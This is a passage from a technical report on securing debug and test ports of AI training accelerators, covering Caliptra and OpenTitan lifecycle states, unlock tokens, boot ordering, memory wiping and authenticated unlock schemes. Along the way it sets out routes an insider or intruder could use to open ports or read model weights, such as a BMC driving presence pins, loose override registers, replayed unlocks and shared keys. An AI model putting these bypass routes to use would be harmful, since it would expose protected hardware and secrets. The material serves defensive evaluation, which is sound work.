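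This order protects the unique device secret (UDS). The factory can write the UDS only once the chip is in MANUF, when DFT_EN is already low, so the full scan chains are off before the UDS is written. The scan chains come back on in RMA, but Caliptra then enters debug mode and clears its working copy of the UDS.

A buyer should worry most about chips in the MANUF state, which can run software but have an open chip-level TAP. Caliptra's own core stays closed to debuggers until it is separately unlocked. This protects the UDS but not necessarily the accelerator's memory. A careless or dishonest supplier could ship such a chip, and a user running ordinary workloads might never notice. Reading the lifecycle state on delivery would reveal the problem.

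### Moving forward with tokens and a pin

The lifecycle can only move forward, because a fuse can only change in one direction. OpenTitan stores the state in 20 words of 16 bits, each with six extra bits for error correction. A word can take six values between blank and fully programmed, and each value contains all the set bits of the one before it. Moving to a later state sets more bits, so going back would require clearing some.

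In OpenTitan's published table of codes, moving from PROD to RMA changes all 20 words and sets 96 further bits. A chip in PROD_END can never reach RMA, because two of its words already contain bits that the RMA code leaves unset. Both the fuse patterns and the controller's rules therefore block that move. For the same reason, a chip in PROD can't later become PROD_END. Caliptra's codes must differ somewhat, since its chips go from MANUF to PROD and OpenTitan's codes would not allow the equivalent step.

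Most forward moves also require a token, a 128-bit number that works like a password. Someone sends the token to the lifecycle controller, which does the following:

1. It adds one to a counter in the fuses.
2. It checks that the requested move is legal from the current state.
3. It hashes the token and compares the result with a stored hash, three times.
4. If all three comparisons match, it writes the new state to the fuses.
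5. Whether or not the move succeeded, it turns off its debug outputs and leaves the chip inert until a restart.

The chip stores only a hash of the token, so someone who reads the fuses still doesn't have the token itself. The controller rejects all further attempts once the counter reaches 24. It counts each attempt before checking the token, so cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't restore the attempt. An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a 128-bit number in 24 attempts.

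Because of the restart in step 5, an insider can't move a working accelerator to RMA and read a running job from it. The lifecycle controller doesn't clear HBM, though. When debug mode begins, the subsystem signals the host chip to wipe its own secrets, and the accelerator's designers have to build the chip to act on that signal.

The token that takes a chip out of RAW is the same for every chip of a design, and its hash is built into the circuit rather than stored in fuses. CHIPS Alliance tells integrators, the companies that build Caliptra into their chips, to generate their own random value for this token and to keep the hash out of the scan chains. A leak would mainly affect blank chips, which hold no secrets yet. The other tokens share one fuse partition that can be locked only once, and the factory can't add missing tokens after locking it. The later section on unlock keys covers who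 should hold these tokens.

Caliptra adds a physical-presence pin for moves to the RMA and SCRAP states. The controller discards the request unless the pin stays high until the move is complete. Moving from PROD to RMA also requires a token, but moving to SCRAP requires neither a token nor the owner's consent.

The physical-presence pin matters because SCRAP is irreversible. OpenTitan has no such pin, and its manufacturing test plan includes moving chips to SCRAP from several states, including PROD_END, through the controller's TAP. Some BMCs can drive the TAPs of host processors. If a BMC can also drive an accelerator's TAP, an intruder could use it to destroy accelerators remotely when there is no pin to prevent it. A BMC that controls both the TAP and the pin can assert physical presence itself, so a buyer should check the board schematic to see what drives the pin. A chip that doesn't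 use the pin should tie it low.

### Why one bit is not enough

The simplest debug gate would use one bit, with 0 for closed and 1 for open. If a voltage disturbance or a failing cell flips that bit from 0 to 1, the port opens.

OpenTitan's lifecycle controller sends each signal over four wires. The pattern 0101 means on, 1010 means off, and the other 14 patterns are invalid. An attacker would have to flip all four bits to change a signal from off to on. A fault that forces every wire to 0 or every wire to 1 would not turn the signal on either, because 0000 and 1111 are invalid.

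Suppose a disturbance gives each bit an independent 1% chance of flipping:

| | One-bit flag | Four-bit code |
|---|---|---|
| Port opens | 1% | 0.000001% |
| Error leaves the port closed | Not possible | About 3.9% |
| Signal unchanged | 99% | About 96.1% |

The longer code makes an accidental opening a million times less likely, but it makes an error of some kind about four times more likely because more bits can go wrong. This is a good tradeoff if the chip keeps the port closed when it reads an invalid pattern. Real attacks are more selective than random noise, so the table illustrates the principle and doesn't measure any chip's resistance.

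The safe way for the receiving circuit to treat an invalid pattern depends on the signal. A debug-enable signal should count as on only if it is exactly 0101. OpenTitan also has a signal that makes other blocks clear a stored debug permission. A block must clear the permission unless this signal is exactly off, so an invalid pattern also clears it.

Caliptra doesn't extend this protection all the way to the accelerator's ports. In CHIPS Alliance's list of connections, SOC_DFT_EN and SOC_HW_DEBUG_EN leave the subsystem as single wires. A fault on one of these wires would have the same effect as in the one-bit example, however well the lifecycle controller protects its own state. An accelerator maker could add redundancy on its side, and a buyer should ask whether the maker has done so.

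### Repeated checks and dead states

A chip can misread fuses that are set correctly, so OpenTitan reads the lifecycle fuses three times before passing the state on. The first pass fills the registers, the second compares them with the fuses in ascending address order, and the third compares them again in descending order. A single brief disturbance is unlikely to cause the same error in all three passes.

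The controller protects its position in the sequence in a similar way. It records each step as a 16-bit number that differs from every other valid number in at least five bits. The steps always run in one direction, so the controller can't return from a late step to the one that sets the outputs. If it finds an invalid number, it stops in a terminal state and raises an alert.

A fuse pattern that matches no listed state decodes to INVALID. In this state the processor can't run, all debug signals are off, and no transition is possible. The designers therefore didn't have to predict every kind of corruption. Random damage to the fuses makes the chip permanently unusable without revealing anything, whereas if the default were an open state, an attacker could get in just by damaging them.

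The drawback is that an uncorrectable fuse error can make a working accelerator permanently unusable, and the maker can't move it to the RMA state to find out why. Error correction in each fuse word makes this less likely. For hardware that holds valuable weights, losing an occasional part seems better than letting ports open when fuses fail. An all-zero reading matches the RAW state, but the ports are also closed in RAW, and leaving it requires a token and a restart.

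Escalation responds to attacks that the chip detects while running. OpenTitan's alert system has two channels to the lifecycle controller. One makes security blocks wipe their secrets, and the other puts the chip into a temporary version of SCRAP, with all debug outputs off. The chip doesn't write this state to its fuses, so it recovers after a power cycle. A false alarm therefore does no permanent damage, but an attacker with physical access can power-cycle the chip and try again.

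In OpenTitan, software decides which alerts trigger this response. In Caliptra, the integrator must connect the two escalation inputs to a suitable controller, and CHIPS Alliance recommends connecting any clock and voltage monitors too. If a chip maker included the Caliptra lifecycle controller but left these inputs unused, a voltage monitor elsewhere on the chip would have no effect on the debug gate.

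### Choosing between PROD and PROD_END

PROD and PROD_END work identically in daily use. If a PROD chip fails, the maker can move it to RMA and use the full scan chains, but a PROD_END chip can only go to SCRAP. The buyer has to choose between them before the chip leaves the factory.

RMA has safeguards. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* specifies a separate RMA token for each chip, so stealing one doesn't unlock other chips. The hardware erases the owner's flash before the chip enters RMA. The chip's keys also depend on its lifecycle state, so a chip in RMA can't recreate the keys it used in production. These measures also limit what the chip maker, which controls the token, can do to a customer. But they depend on the erasure working and on the maker protecting its tokens, whereas PROD_END doesn't require trusting either.

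A chip in the PROD_END state may still allow debug access. Trippel and colleagues list a debug unlock for PROD and none for PROD_END, but CHIPS Alliance's specification allows an authenticated unlock in both. The unlock requires a debug-intent pin to be high at startup, and a chip maker needs to connect that pin only if it wants the feature. A buyer who chooses PROD_END to remove all debug access should therefore also require the maker to tie the pin low inside the chip.

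OpenTitan doesn't offer debug unlock in production. Its designers argue that a safe version would need limits on time and restarts, a counter in permanent storage, and a fresh challenge for each request. Even then, they consider it too dangerous because an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. Caliptra's designers chose to allow debug unlock, but they require a signed challenge and the erasure of secrets before any port opens. The difference makes sense because a small security chip is much cheaper to replace than an accelerator.

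For most training hardware, PROD is the better choice because it keeps failure analysis possible. PROD_END suits an operator that destroys every failed accelerator on site and so would never use RMA. Such an operator could keep a few PROD units in a laboratory, with no real weights on them, to reproduce faults for the maker.

### Inside the accelerator or on the board

A root of trust can be part of the accelerator, as Caliptra is, or a separate chip on the board, like the two external ones listed in the DGX B300's firmware inventory. Only an internal root of trust can drive the enable wires of a gate inside the accelerator. An external chip can check firmware in flash, hold the accelerator in reset or disconnect its JTAG lines, but a technician with a soldering iron can bypass a connection on the board.

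The server maker can choose an external chip independently of the accelerator, replace it if it proves flawed, and use it to protect parts without their own root of trust, such as programmable logic. The external chip also gives the buyer a check on the accelerator's firmware that doesn't come from the accelerator's maker. It can work alongside an internal root of trust. CHIPS Alliance, for example, describes Caliptra authenticating itself to a separate TPM, a standard security chip for computers. For debug ports, however, an external chip can't replace the internal root of trust.

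A chip that a vendor says "includes Caliptra" may not have the lifecycle controller described here. In passive mode, the host chip manages its own boot storage and uses Caliptra as a root of trust for measurements. In subsystem mode, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. The lifecycle controller is part of the subsystem, so a chip with only the Caliptra core could control debug access through a different circuit. The buyer should ask which mode the chip uses and which circuit controls the chip-level TAP.

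### Open and proprietary designs

An open design lets outsiders check the state table, simulate the controller and look for mistakes before buying. It also lets attackers study the circuits, but the protection relies on secret tokens and keys, and a state-backed attacker could probably reverse-engineer a proprietary design anyway or recruit someone who knows it. A proprietary controller may be just as good, but the buyer has to take the vendor's word for it or negotiate access to the design under a confidentiality agreement.

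Even a Caliptra chip is only partly open source. The fuses are a proprietary block from another supplier, with its own test interface. CHIPS Alliance requires integrators to ensure that nobody can read or program arbitrary fuses through that interface, and to disable the block's debug access in production. An integrator who forgot to do this would leave a route to the fuses that the lifecycle controller doesn't cover. The integrator also supplies its own logic for routing the JTAG pins between TAPs. Publishing a design doesn't prove that the finished silicon matches it, so a buyer still has to test the chip.

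### The port that stays reachable

The lifecycle controller's TAP stays open in every state, including SCRAP, because the factory needs it to send tokens and to read the state of a dead chip. When SOC_HW_DEBUG_EN is low, the chip's JTAG pins connect to this TAP instead of the chip-level one. A tool that scans a correctly closed Caliptra chip may therefore still get a response, and a tester has to find out which TAP is responding.

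This TAP gives access to the controller's registers but not to the accelerator's memory. An attacker with a cable can read the lifecycle state and submit tokens. The attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a token, but wrong guesses use up the 24 attempts. If Caliptra keeps OpenTitan's limit, a malicious technician could permanently prevent a PROD chip from entering RMA. Software can reach the same registers over the chip's internal bus, so the integrator should restrict that route too. The inventory should list this TAP in its own row, with "open" as its state after reset.

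### The override registers

The second limit is that Caliptra doesn't decide which of the accelerator's test and debug functions an authorised unlock opens. When it approves a request, it sets one bit in a list of debug levels (eight by default). The integrator uses override registers to choose which levels raise SOC_DFT_EN and SOC_HW_DEBUG_EN.

CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification describes these registers as an OR gate that can enable a function even if Caliptra has not explicitly enabled it, though only in production debug mode. Read quickly, this could suggest that anyone who can write to the registers can open the port. The integration specification is more precise: the hardware first combines the registers with Caliptra's approved levels using AND. Taken together, the two descriptions imply this rule:

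*enable = lifecycle signal OR any bit of (approved levels AND override register)*

In PROD, the lifecycle signal is low. If Caliptra has not approved any level, every approved-level bit is 0, so the result stays 0 whatever the register contains. If Caliptra approves the fifth level, the port opens only if the register's fifth bit is 1.

If an integrator sets too many bits in a register, someone with a key for the lowest level of access can get much more than the key was supposed to allow. Setting all the bits for SOC_HW_DEBUG_EN, for example, lets any approved level open the chip-level TAP, including one that the maker intended for a minor diagnostic.

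The maker can fix the register values in the design or have the second processor's boot ROM set them at startup. Another setting specifies an additional component that may configure the subsystem. For debugging, the integrator can set it to all ones, which lets every component on the internal bus configure the subsystem. A production chip should never have this value. Before buying, an operator should ask what the override values are, what each debug level opens, and when the registers lock. The vendor should also show in simulation that both signals stay low when the registers are filled with ones and Caliptra has not approved an unlock.

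## Ordering the boot so that no port opens before firmware is checked

A gate that starts closed gives little protection if the chip then runs unchecked code that can open it. The table lists the boot steps in a safe order for an accelerator with an internal root of trust, with what can go wrong if a step comes too late and what a tester would see. The later section on testing covers the standard weakness categories for these errors.

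| Step | If it comes too late | What a tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware holds every port closed | A port is open until something closes it | A tool connected during power-up gets a brief reply, then silence |
| 2. Hardware reads the fuses | The chip acts on blank or leftover values | Debug access differs from one boot to the next, or the chip doesn't start |
| 3. Hardware decodes the lifecycle state | The boot ROM applies the rules for the wrong state | A production chip accepts firmware signed with a test key |
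| 4. The root of trust leaves reset | Other processors run code that nothing has measured | The attestation report omits the first code that ran |
| 5. The boot ROM runs and clears old data | Data or settings survive from the previous session | A pattern written before the reset is still there afterwards |
| 6. The boot ROM verifies the firmware | Unsigned code runs, if only briefly | An image with a broken signature prints a character or changes a pin |
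| 7. The root of trust sets the debug policy and locks it | Later software can rewrite the policy | A test program changes a policy register after boot |
| 8. The main processors leave reset | Not a security problem, but if they start early they can race the root of trust to the policy registers | Bus traffic from the main processors appears before the lock is set |

The chip must decode its lifecycle state early, as Caliptra's core shows. The core reads the state from three wires. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, 111 means a production chip with debug locked, 011 means a production chip with debug unlocked, and the default, 000, means a blank chip with debug unlocked. If the core started while all three wires were still at 0, its JTAG port would be open. The core would use debug values in place of its real secrets, so its identity would be safe, but an attacker could still control it. The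 Caliptra Subsystem avoids this by decoding the lifecycle state before it releases the core.

OpenTitan's boot ROM needs the lifecycle state to choose which signing keys to accept. The *Mask ROM Specification* lists production keys that are valid in every state and test keys that are valid only in TEST_UNLOCKED and RMA. Makers often guard test keys less carefully, so a ROM that used the wrong state could accept firmware from anyone who had obtained a test key.

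The lifecycle controller also needs a clock that an attacker can't control. CHIPS Alliance tells integrators to start it on a clock generated inside the chip, because someone who supplied the clock could stretch its cycles to disturb the controller. The controller can switch to an external clock only in the RAW, test and RMA states. According to OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces*, it keeps decoding its stored state after startup and triggers the escalation response if it finds a mismatch.

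### Caliptra's boot sequence

The Caliptra Subsystem's second processor, the one for the chip maker's firmware, is called the manufacturer control unit (MCU). A hardware block called the manufacturer control interface (MCI) holds the configuration registers and the boot sequencer. In the normal configuration, the subsystem starts as follows:

1. The accelerator's power logic releases the MCI from reset.
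2. The sequencer samples a set of input pins, including the debug-intent pin.
3. It starts the fuse controller, then the lifecycle controller.
4. It releases the MCU, which runs its boot ROM.
5. The MCU's ROM releases Caliptra's core. Hardware in the core reads the secret fuses, which the MCU can't access.
6. The MCU's ROM copies the other fuse values into registers, locks the configuration and signals that it has finished.
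7. Caliptra's ROM starts. It loads and verifies Caliptra's firmware.
8. Caliptra's firmware verifies a signed list of the chip's approved firmware, then uses it to check the MCU's firmware.
9. The MCU restarts into its verified firmware and fetches the accelerator's remaining firmware. Caliptra authorises each piece.

Caliptra locks its debug configuration in step 6, before it verifies any firmware. This is stricter than the general sequence in the table, and it prevents a flaw in the firmware from changing the locked settings.

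The MCU's ROM runs first, before Caliptra's. CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to use Caliptra's code unmodified, but they can add their own startup code to the MCU's ROM. That ROM must send Caliptra measurements of any security-sensitive code or settings it loads. Caliptra's ROM can hold eight of these measurements before its firmware starts. If the MCU sends more, the chip must disable attestation until the next cold reset.

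The chip maker also controls the start and end of the sequence. Before step 1, the accelerator's own hardware may set up clocks, pins and test logic. At the end, the wires that release the main processors from reset are specific to each chip. A buyer should ask for a timing diagram that shows the chip-level TAP closed from the first clock tick and the main processors held in reset until the debug settings are locked.

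### The debug-intent pin

In production, Caliptra won't start a debug unlock unless the debug-intent pin was high when the subsystem left reset. The hardware samples the pin once per cold boot, and software on the chip's internal bus can't change the sampled value. A debugger can write to the register that holds this value, but on a locked production chip the debugger gets access only if the pin was already high.

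When the hardware detects the pin, it erases Caliptra's secrets before exposing the debug interfaces. These secrets include the UDS and the field entropy, up to two 16-byte random values that an owner can write into fuses after delivery. The owner's values give the chip a second identity that someone who stole the UDS during manufacture can't reproduce. If the chip has already loaded its secrets into the core, the hardware clears them and the vault of keys derived from them. Otherwise, the chip may never load them.

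The erasure affects only the working copies. The originals stay in the fuses, so the chip recovers its identity after a cold boot with the pin low. During debugging, Caliptra uses a publicly known debug value in place of the UDS, so its signatures do not prove that the chip is genuine.

If the order were reversed, an attacker could connect a debugger and read the UDS before the erasure finished. A tester can check the order in simulation by loading known secrets, raising the pin at different times and confirming that the debug interfaces never return those secrets.

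Before anyone authenticates, the pin connects the JTAG pins to Caliptra's TAP so that a tool can submit an unlock request, and it turns on a debug interface to part of the MCI. CHIPS Alliance makes some of the MCI's registers available as soon as this interface is on and others only after a completed unlock. Access to the MCU's memory and its record of executed instructions also requires the completed unlock. A breakpoint can pause the sequencer so that an engineer can configure the MCI before either processor starts. The buyer should ask which registers a person can change at that point, because the chip hasn't yet checked that person's authority.

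Caliptra's firmware can also approve an unlock while the chip is running, but only if the pin was high before reset. CHIPS Alliance added this rule so that software alone can't start an unlock. An insider who holds a valid unlock key therefore can't open a port in the middle of a training run. They would have to restart the accelerator with the pin high, which would stop the job and should cause the next attestation check to fail.

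This protection also prevents honest engineers from examining a hung accelerator in the state in which it failed. An operator might keep the pin high on every machine to avoid this, but those machines would then start without their real identities. As with the physical-presence pin, the buyer should check whether the BMC can drive this pin, because an intruder who controls the BMC could then restart the chip with the pin high.

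### Clearing the accelerator's memory

Caliptra erases the root of trust's own secrets, but model weights in HBM are outside its reach, so the accelerator must clear them separately when the subsystem signals that debug mode is starting. Copies may also remain in caches, on-chip memory and compute-core registers, where a debugger might reach them.

A safe design would take these steps in order:

1. Stop the compute cores and every engine that can write to memory.
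2. Delete the accelerator's encryption keys.
3. Overwrite HBM, the caches and the other on-chip memory.
4. Send a completion signal from the hardware that did the overwriting.
5. Open the gate only if the unlock is approved and the completion signal is on.

The last condition prevents a race between overwriting the memory and reading it through the port. Overwriting 80 gigabytes of HBM at an assumed 3 terabytes per second takes about 27 milliseconds. If the port opened when the overwriting began, an attacker reading one key every five microseconds over JTAG could read thousands of keys in that time. An engineer can test for this by filling HBM with a known pattern, unlocking the port and immediately searching for the pattern.

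Restarting the accelerator does not reliably erase its memory. HBM may stay powered when only the root of trust resets, and because HBM is a type of DRAM, it can retain some data for seconds after losing power. If the accelerator encrypts its HBM, deleting the key is faster than overwriting the memory, but the designers must be sure that no other copy of the key exists.

The hardest case is an accelerator too broken to finish the overwrite. Its port should stay closed, even though this is the part an engineer most wants to examine. Overwriting also destroys evidence about the fault. Laboratory units without real weights, mentioned earlier, partly solve both problems.

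NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs appear to have some of the necessary mechanisms. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines confidential computing on the H100, a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's owner. Drawing on NVIDIA's patents, it describes a security processor that can reset the GPU, delete its session keys and wipe its memory before the memory becomes visible to the host. This protects against access over the server's internal bus, but the paper doesn't establish that the GPU performs the same wipe before a JTAG unlock.

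### The key hashes that the MCU copies

To approve a production unlock, Caliptra checks the requester's public keys against a hash that the chip maker put in the fuses. It reads a copy of that hash from the MCI's registers. Anyone who could change the copy could substitute the hash of their own keys and complete the normal unlock procedure without stealing a legitimate key.

The MCU's boot ROM makes the copy. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* traces eight hashes, each 384 bits long, from the fuses into 96 registers of 32 bits. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* warns that these registers have no access protection until the ROM sets a lock called SS_CONFIG_DONE_STICKY. Another component on the internal bus could change a hash in the meantime. The reference ROM deals with this as follows:

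1. It reads the hashes from the fuses and writes them to the registers.
2. It sets SS_CONFIG_DONE_STICKY and a second lock, SS_CONFIG_DONE.
3. It reads both locks back to confirm that they are set.
4. It reads the hashes back and compares them with the fuse values.
5. If anything differs, it reports a fatal error and halts.

The ROM has to lock the hashes before comparing them. Otherwise, an attacker could change one between the two steps, and the ROM would lock the wrong value. It also has to lock the hashes before the MCU signals that the fuse values are ready, because that signal allows Caliptra's ROM to start and accept unlock requests.

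Once set, SS_CONFIG_DONE_STICKY protects the hashes until the next cold reset. An attacker therefore has only a short time to change them, and needs a component that can write to the internal bus during that time. The debug-intent pin must also be high. Keeping the accelerator's main processors in reset rules out the most obvious components. A DMA engine, which moves data without a processor, or a link to the host could still change the hashes if the chip maker enabled it early.

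These checks are in a reference ROM, and a chip maker may write its own ROM. Caliptra also has a configuration without an MCU ROM, in which another part of the accelerator does this work. The buyer should ask which component copies the hashes and who has reviewed its code. The vendor can show in simulation that the boot halts if one register is changed between steps 1 and 2.

### Warm resets

A cold reset starts the chip from power-on. A warm reset restarts it without removing power, so some memory and settings survive. In Caliptra, neither processor reloads its firmware after a warm reset. Before running the firmware again, the MCU's ROM checks only that the firmware's starting location isn't empty.

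That shortcut is safe if nobody could have changed the firmware since it was verified. But an engineer can rewrite the MCU's memory during a debug session. If a warm reset then locked the chip again, the altered firmware would run without a new signature check, and the chip would appear normal. CHIPS Alliance therefore allows a chip to go from locked to unlocked without a cold boot but requires a cold boot to lock it again. According to CHIPS Alliance, debug mode also leaves the settings of Caliptra's random number source unlocked. This matters because unlock challenges depend on unpredictable numbers.

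The integrator has to enforce the cold-boot rule, because Caliptra's hardware rereads its security state at every warm reset and could accept a change back to locked if the surrounding chip signalled one. A tester can check enforcement by unlocking a sample chip, altering a byte of the MCU's firmware, performing a warm reset and seeing whether the chip reports that debug is locked.

The configuration lock SS_CONFIG_DONE_STICKY survives a warm reset, so the key hashes stay protected and the chip doesn't sample the debug-intent pin again. A warm reset clears the SS_CONFIG_DONE lock, so the MCU's ROM has to set it again and confirm that it is set. A custom ROM that omitted this step would leave some settings open only after a warm reset, so a tester who always power-cycled the chip would miss the error.

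### Recovery and failed verification

When firmware is damaged, many chips fall back to a recovery mode that loads a replacement over a serial or USB connection. Recovery code is easy to neglect because it rarely runs, but an attacker can often force a chip to run it. Recovery mode needs the same signature and version checks as a normal boot, with the ports closed throughout.

The Caliptra Subsystem reduces this risk by using the same loading path for both. At every cold boot, another component, typically the BMC, sends firmware over an interface originally designed for recovery. The interface stays blocked until Caliptra's ROM is ready, and the ROM authenticates what it receives. A compromised BMC can stop the accelerator from starting by withholding firmware, but it can't make the ROM accept unsigned firmware.

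If a signature check fails, Caliptra notifies the rest of the chip that it needs recovery. The MCU's ROM can record error codes in registers, and a watchdog timer resets the MCU if the boot stops making progress. Neither response should change the debug gate.

A failed boot should leave the debug port closed, even though that is when engineers most need it. Anyone who can corrupt the flash memory can make verification fail, so if a failure opened the port, a server administrator with access to firmware updates could open it on demand. Error codes give engineers some information without that risk, and they can request an authenticated unlock if they need more.

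If the boot fails late, the chip may already have locked some of its settings. Open Se Cura's *Pseudo-code for Mask ROM Secure Boot Process*, which reproduces an early OpenTitan draft, specifies a reboot in this case instead of trying the next firmware image. The next image might need different settings, and rebooting avoids having to undo the locks.

A tester should repeat the JTAG scan after a warm reset, during recovery and after a failed signature check. With the debug-intent pin low, each scan should give the same result. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a locked production chip exposes only the lifecycle controller's TAP.

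### Who opens the port on other chips

Texas Instruments and AMD both use a dedicated on-chip controller to open JTAG. Their documents cover embedded processors and programmable chips, but accelerator makers also have to choose what opens JTAG.

On Texas Instruments' K3 processors, the controller is a small core, the M3, that runs the company's System Firmware. The company's *Secure Debug User Guide* describes two secure variants. The fully enforced one starts with every JTAG port closed. The "field securable" one, which the customer has not yet locked down, closes only the M3's port. A buyer who sees "high security" on a parts list therefore needs to know which variant it is.

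To open a port, someone sends System Firmware a signed debug certificate, either from software on the chip or through a mailbox that remains reachable over JTAG. System Firmware then does the following:

1. It verifies the signature and compares the hash of the public key with the fuses.
2. It checks that the certificate names this chip and isn't older than the minimum version.
3. It checks the requested level of access and the list of cores to open.
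4. It opens those cores. The M3's own port stays closed, and no software can open it.

Keeping the M3 closed prevents a debugger from taking over the processor that makes the decision. The customer can also turn off run-time unlocking in the board configuration, but Texas Instruments warns that this doesn't block every way to open a debug port. The certificate for the boot loader, which runs on a different core, the R5, can contain an instruction to open the R5's JTAG port. The chip's ROM acts on that instruction regardless of the run-time setting, which takes effect later in the boot. An insider who can sign a boot loader could therefore open the R5 on a chip whose configuration forbids run-time unlocking.

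Another setting makes System Firmware skip the chip-identity check so that one certificate works on many devices. Texas Instruments says customers must not use this setting in production.

AMD's *Authenticated JTAG* (2026) describes the debug port on Versal chips, which combine processors with programmable logic. Under secure boot, the port isn't fully enabled, but it can receive a signed message. If the signature is valid, the chip's platform management controller enables JTAG. If the signature is invalid, the chip can log and ignore the message or go into a secure lockdown. Lockdown makes guessing harder for an attacker, but it also lets a malicious technician easily interrupt a machine.

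The feature is off on a new Versal chip and turns on automatically when the customer programs the hash of the public key for secure boot. A customer who wants only secure boot therefore also gets a way to open JTAG, unless they program the fuses that permanently disable it. An inventory should record those fuses separately from the secure boot setting.

Both designs, like Caliptra, depend on correct controller firmware or ROM. The differences that matter most to a buyer are whether the controller's own port can open, whether an earlier boot stage can bypass the controller's policy, and whether an unlock erases secrets first. Caliptra's documentation specifies the last of these for the root of trust, while the Texas Instruments and AMD descriptions focus on authorisation.

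### What researchers found in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs

NVIDIA publishes no equivalent specification for its GPUs. Gu and colleagues pieced together the H100's boot from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, company patents and talks, and their own monitoring of the driver. They identified this chain:

1. An external root of trust, if the board has one, checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU. The FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware independently.
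2. The driver on the host places two firmware images for the GPU System Processor (GSP) in unprotected system memory. The GSP handles the GPU's initialisation and resource management.
3. The driver sends the FSP the first image's address, hashes, public keys and signatures.
4. The FSP copies the first image, verifies it and allows it to run.
5. The first image copies the second into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.
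6. The GSP starts SEC2, the security processor that can wipe GPU memory.

In steps 4 and 5, the GPU copies each image before verifying it. If it verified the image in host memory first, a malicious host could replace the image before the GPU copied it.

Gu and colleagues also measured how much of the GPU's register space the host could read over PCIe, making about 4.2 million reads with confidential computing off and the same number with it on. With it off, 7.94% of reads returned nonzero values that weren't error codes. With it on, a hardware firewall hid most registers, and 99.78% of reads returned zero. Still, 1,042 locations returned nonzero values, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what those locations do. Some zeros may come from unused addresses, so the scan shows a large reduction in visibility but can't prove that every debug register is closed. The confidential computing setting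 takes effect only after a GPU reset, so turning it on doesn't immediately protect a running machine.

The researchers couldn't observe how the GSP hands control to SEC2 during boot, because that happens entirely inside the GPU. They also found conflicting accounts of which processor sets up confidential computing and produces attestation reports. NVIDIA assigned both jobs to the FSP in a talk, but to SEC2 in its patents. Driver code suggests that SEC2 can also start the GSP on the newer Blackwell GPUs, so the boot order may have changed between generations.

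Gu and colleagues argue that the division of work does not affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the division can matter to a buyer assessing debug ports. If SEC2 controls the debug gate, for example, its policy might not be in place until the end of the chain, and the hardware would have to keep the gate closed by default until then. The buyer should ask NVIDIA which processor sets the policy, when it locks and whether the answer is the same for Hopper and Blackwell.

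## Authenticating a request to open a port

Once a chip has booted with its ports closed, the legitimate way to open one is to send a request that the chip approves. The chip can't see who is holding the cable, so it has to decide from the messages it receives. Those messages should prove four things:

- The requester has authority to open a port.
- That authority covers this device.
- It covers this level of access.
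- It applies now and isn't left over from an earlier repair.

An insider can exploit any missing check. If the chip doesn't check which device a permission covers, a technician with permission to debug a laboratory unit can use that permission on a machine that holds model weights. If the chip doesn't check the level of access, permission to read an error log may also open the accelerator's memory. If it doesn't check when the permission is valid, the technician can record a legitimate unlock and repeat it months later (a replay attack).

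### Four ways to authenticate

The simplest method is a fixed password, which the tool sends and the chip compares with a stored value or hash. The tool sends the same password every time, so anyone who records one session can unlock the chip again. *Securing the debug interface of your devices* (2022), a guide from the processor designer Arm, calls simple password schemes inadequate for modern devices and recommends cryptographic challenge and response.

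In a challenge-response scheme with a shared key, the chip sends the tool a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The tool combines the nonce with a secret key and returns the result. The chip does the same calculation and compares the results. As with attestation, the nonce prevents an attacker from recording a result and reusing it later. But the chip and the tool hold the same key, so an attacker can steal it from either.

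The chip needs only a public key to check a signed request, so an attacker who reads every fuse still can't forge one. Whether an attacker can replay a signed request depends on what it contains. The Texas Instruments debug certificate described earlier names one chip, but the listed checks don't include a fresh nonce, so the same certificate could probably open that chip repeatedly until the customer raised the minimum version.

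A certificate chain lets a key's owner delegate approval. The chip trusts one root key, and the owner of that key signs a certificate for a second key, stating what its holder may approve. The holder then signs individual requests, so the root key can stay in secure storage. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* describes a scheme in which a company that buys chips can issue an access certificate to the company that makes the finished product. The product company can then generate as many unlock tokens as it needs without asking again. This is convenient for repairs, but the issuer may never learn which devices the product company opens.

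| Method | Replay | Reuse on other devices | Excess scope | Later revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed password | Possible after one recording | Possible if devices share the password | Likely, since one password often opens everything | Change the stored value on every device |
| Shared-key challenge and response | Blocked if every nonce is new | Possible if devices share the key | Blocked if each level has its own key | Change the key on every device |
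| Signed message | Blocked if it includes a new nonce | Blocked if it names the device and the chip checks the name | Blocked if it states the level or each level has its own key | Raise a minimum version or stop trusting the key |
| Certificate chain with a signed nonce | Blocked if every nonce is new | Blocked if the signed request or a certificate names the device | Blocked if the chip enforces each certificate's limits | Revoke one certificate or let it expire, and keep the root key |

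For a training accelerator, a signed request with a fresh nonce should be the minimum. A certificate chain is worth the extra complexity if several organisations need to approve unlocks. Its advantage in revocation is limited in practice because a chip can enforce an expiry date only if it has a clock that an attacker can't set back, and many chips have no such clock early in boot.

### What a 56-bit key protects against

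The i.MX8M Mini's "secure" JTAG mode, mentioned in the section on port states, uses a 56-bit key, which gives 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. At a million tries a second, an attacker would need about 2,280 years to try them all, and half that on average to find the right one. Even that rate is too high for the 50-million-bit-per-second JTAG wire assumed earlier, which takes slightly longer than a microsecond just to send the 56 bits.

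The greater danger is that a key leaks. Digi describes several ways for a manufacturer to manage keys. It can program the same key into every device, but then anyone with the leaked key can open them all. It can give each device its own key and keep a database of keys and serial numbers, or it can use a secret algorithm to calculate each key from the serial number.

If an operator's 10,000 accelerators share a key, a technician who learns it while repairing one unit can open the other 9,999. With separate keys, the technician can open only the unit under repair. But anyone who copies the database or learns the algorithm can still open the whole fleet.

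Sharing a key also makes guessing easier. An attacker with 1,000 chips that use the same key could test a different part of the range on each one, which would cut the time from 2,280 years to less than two and a half. A longer key would solve that problem but would not reduce the risk from leaks.

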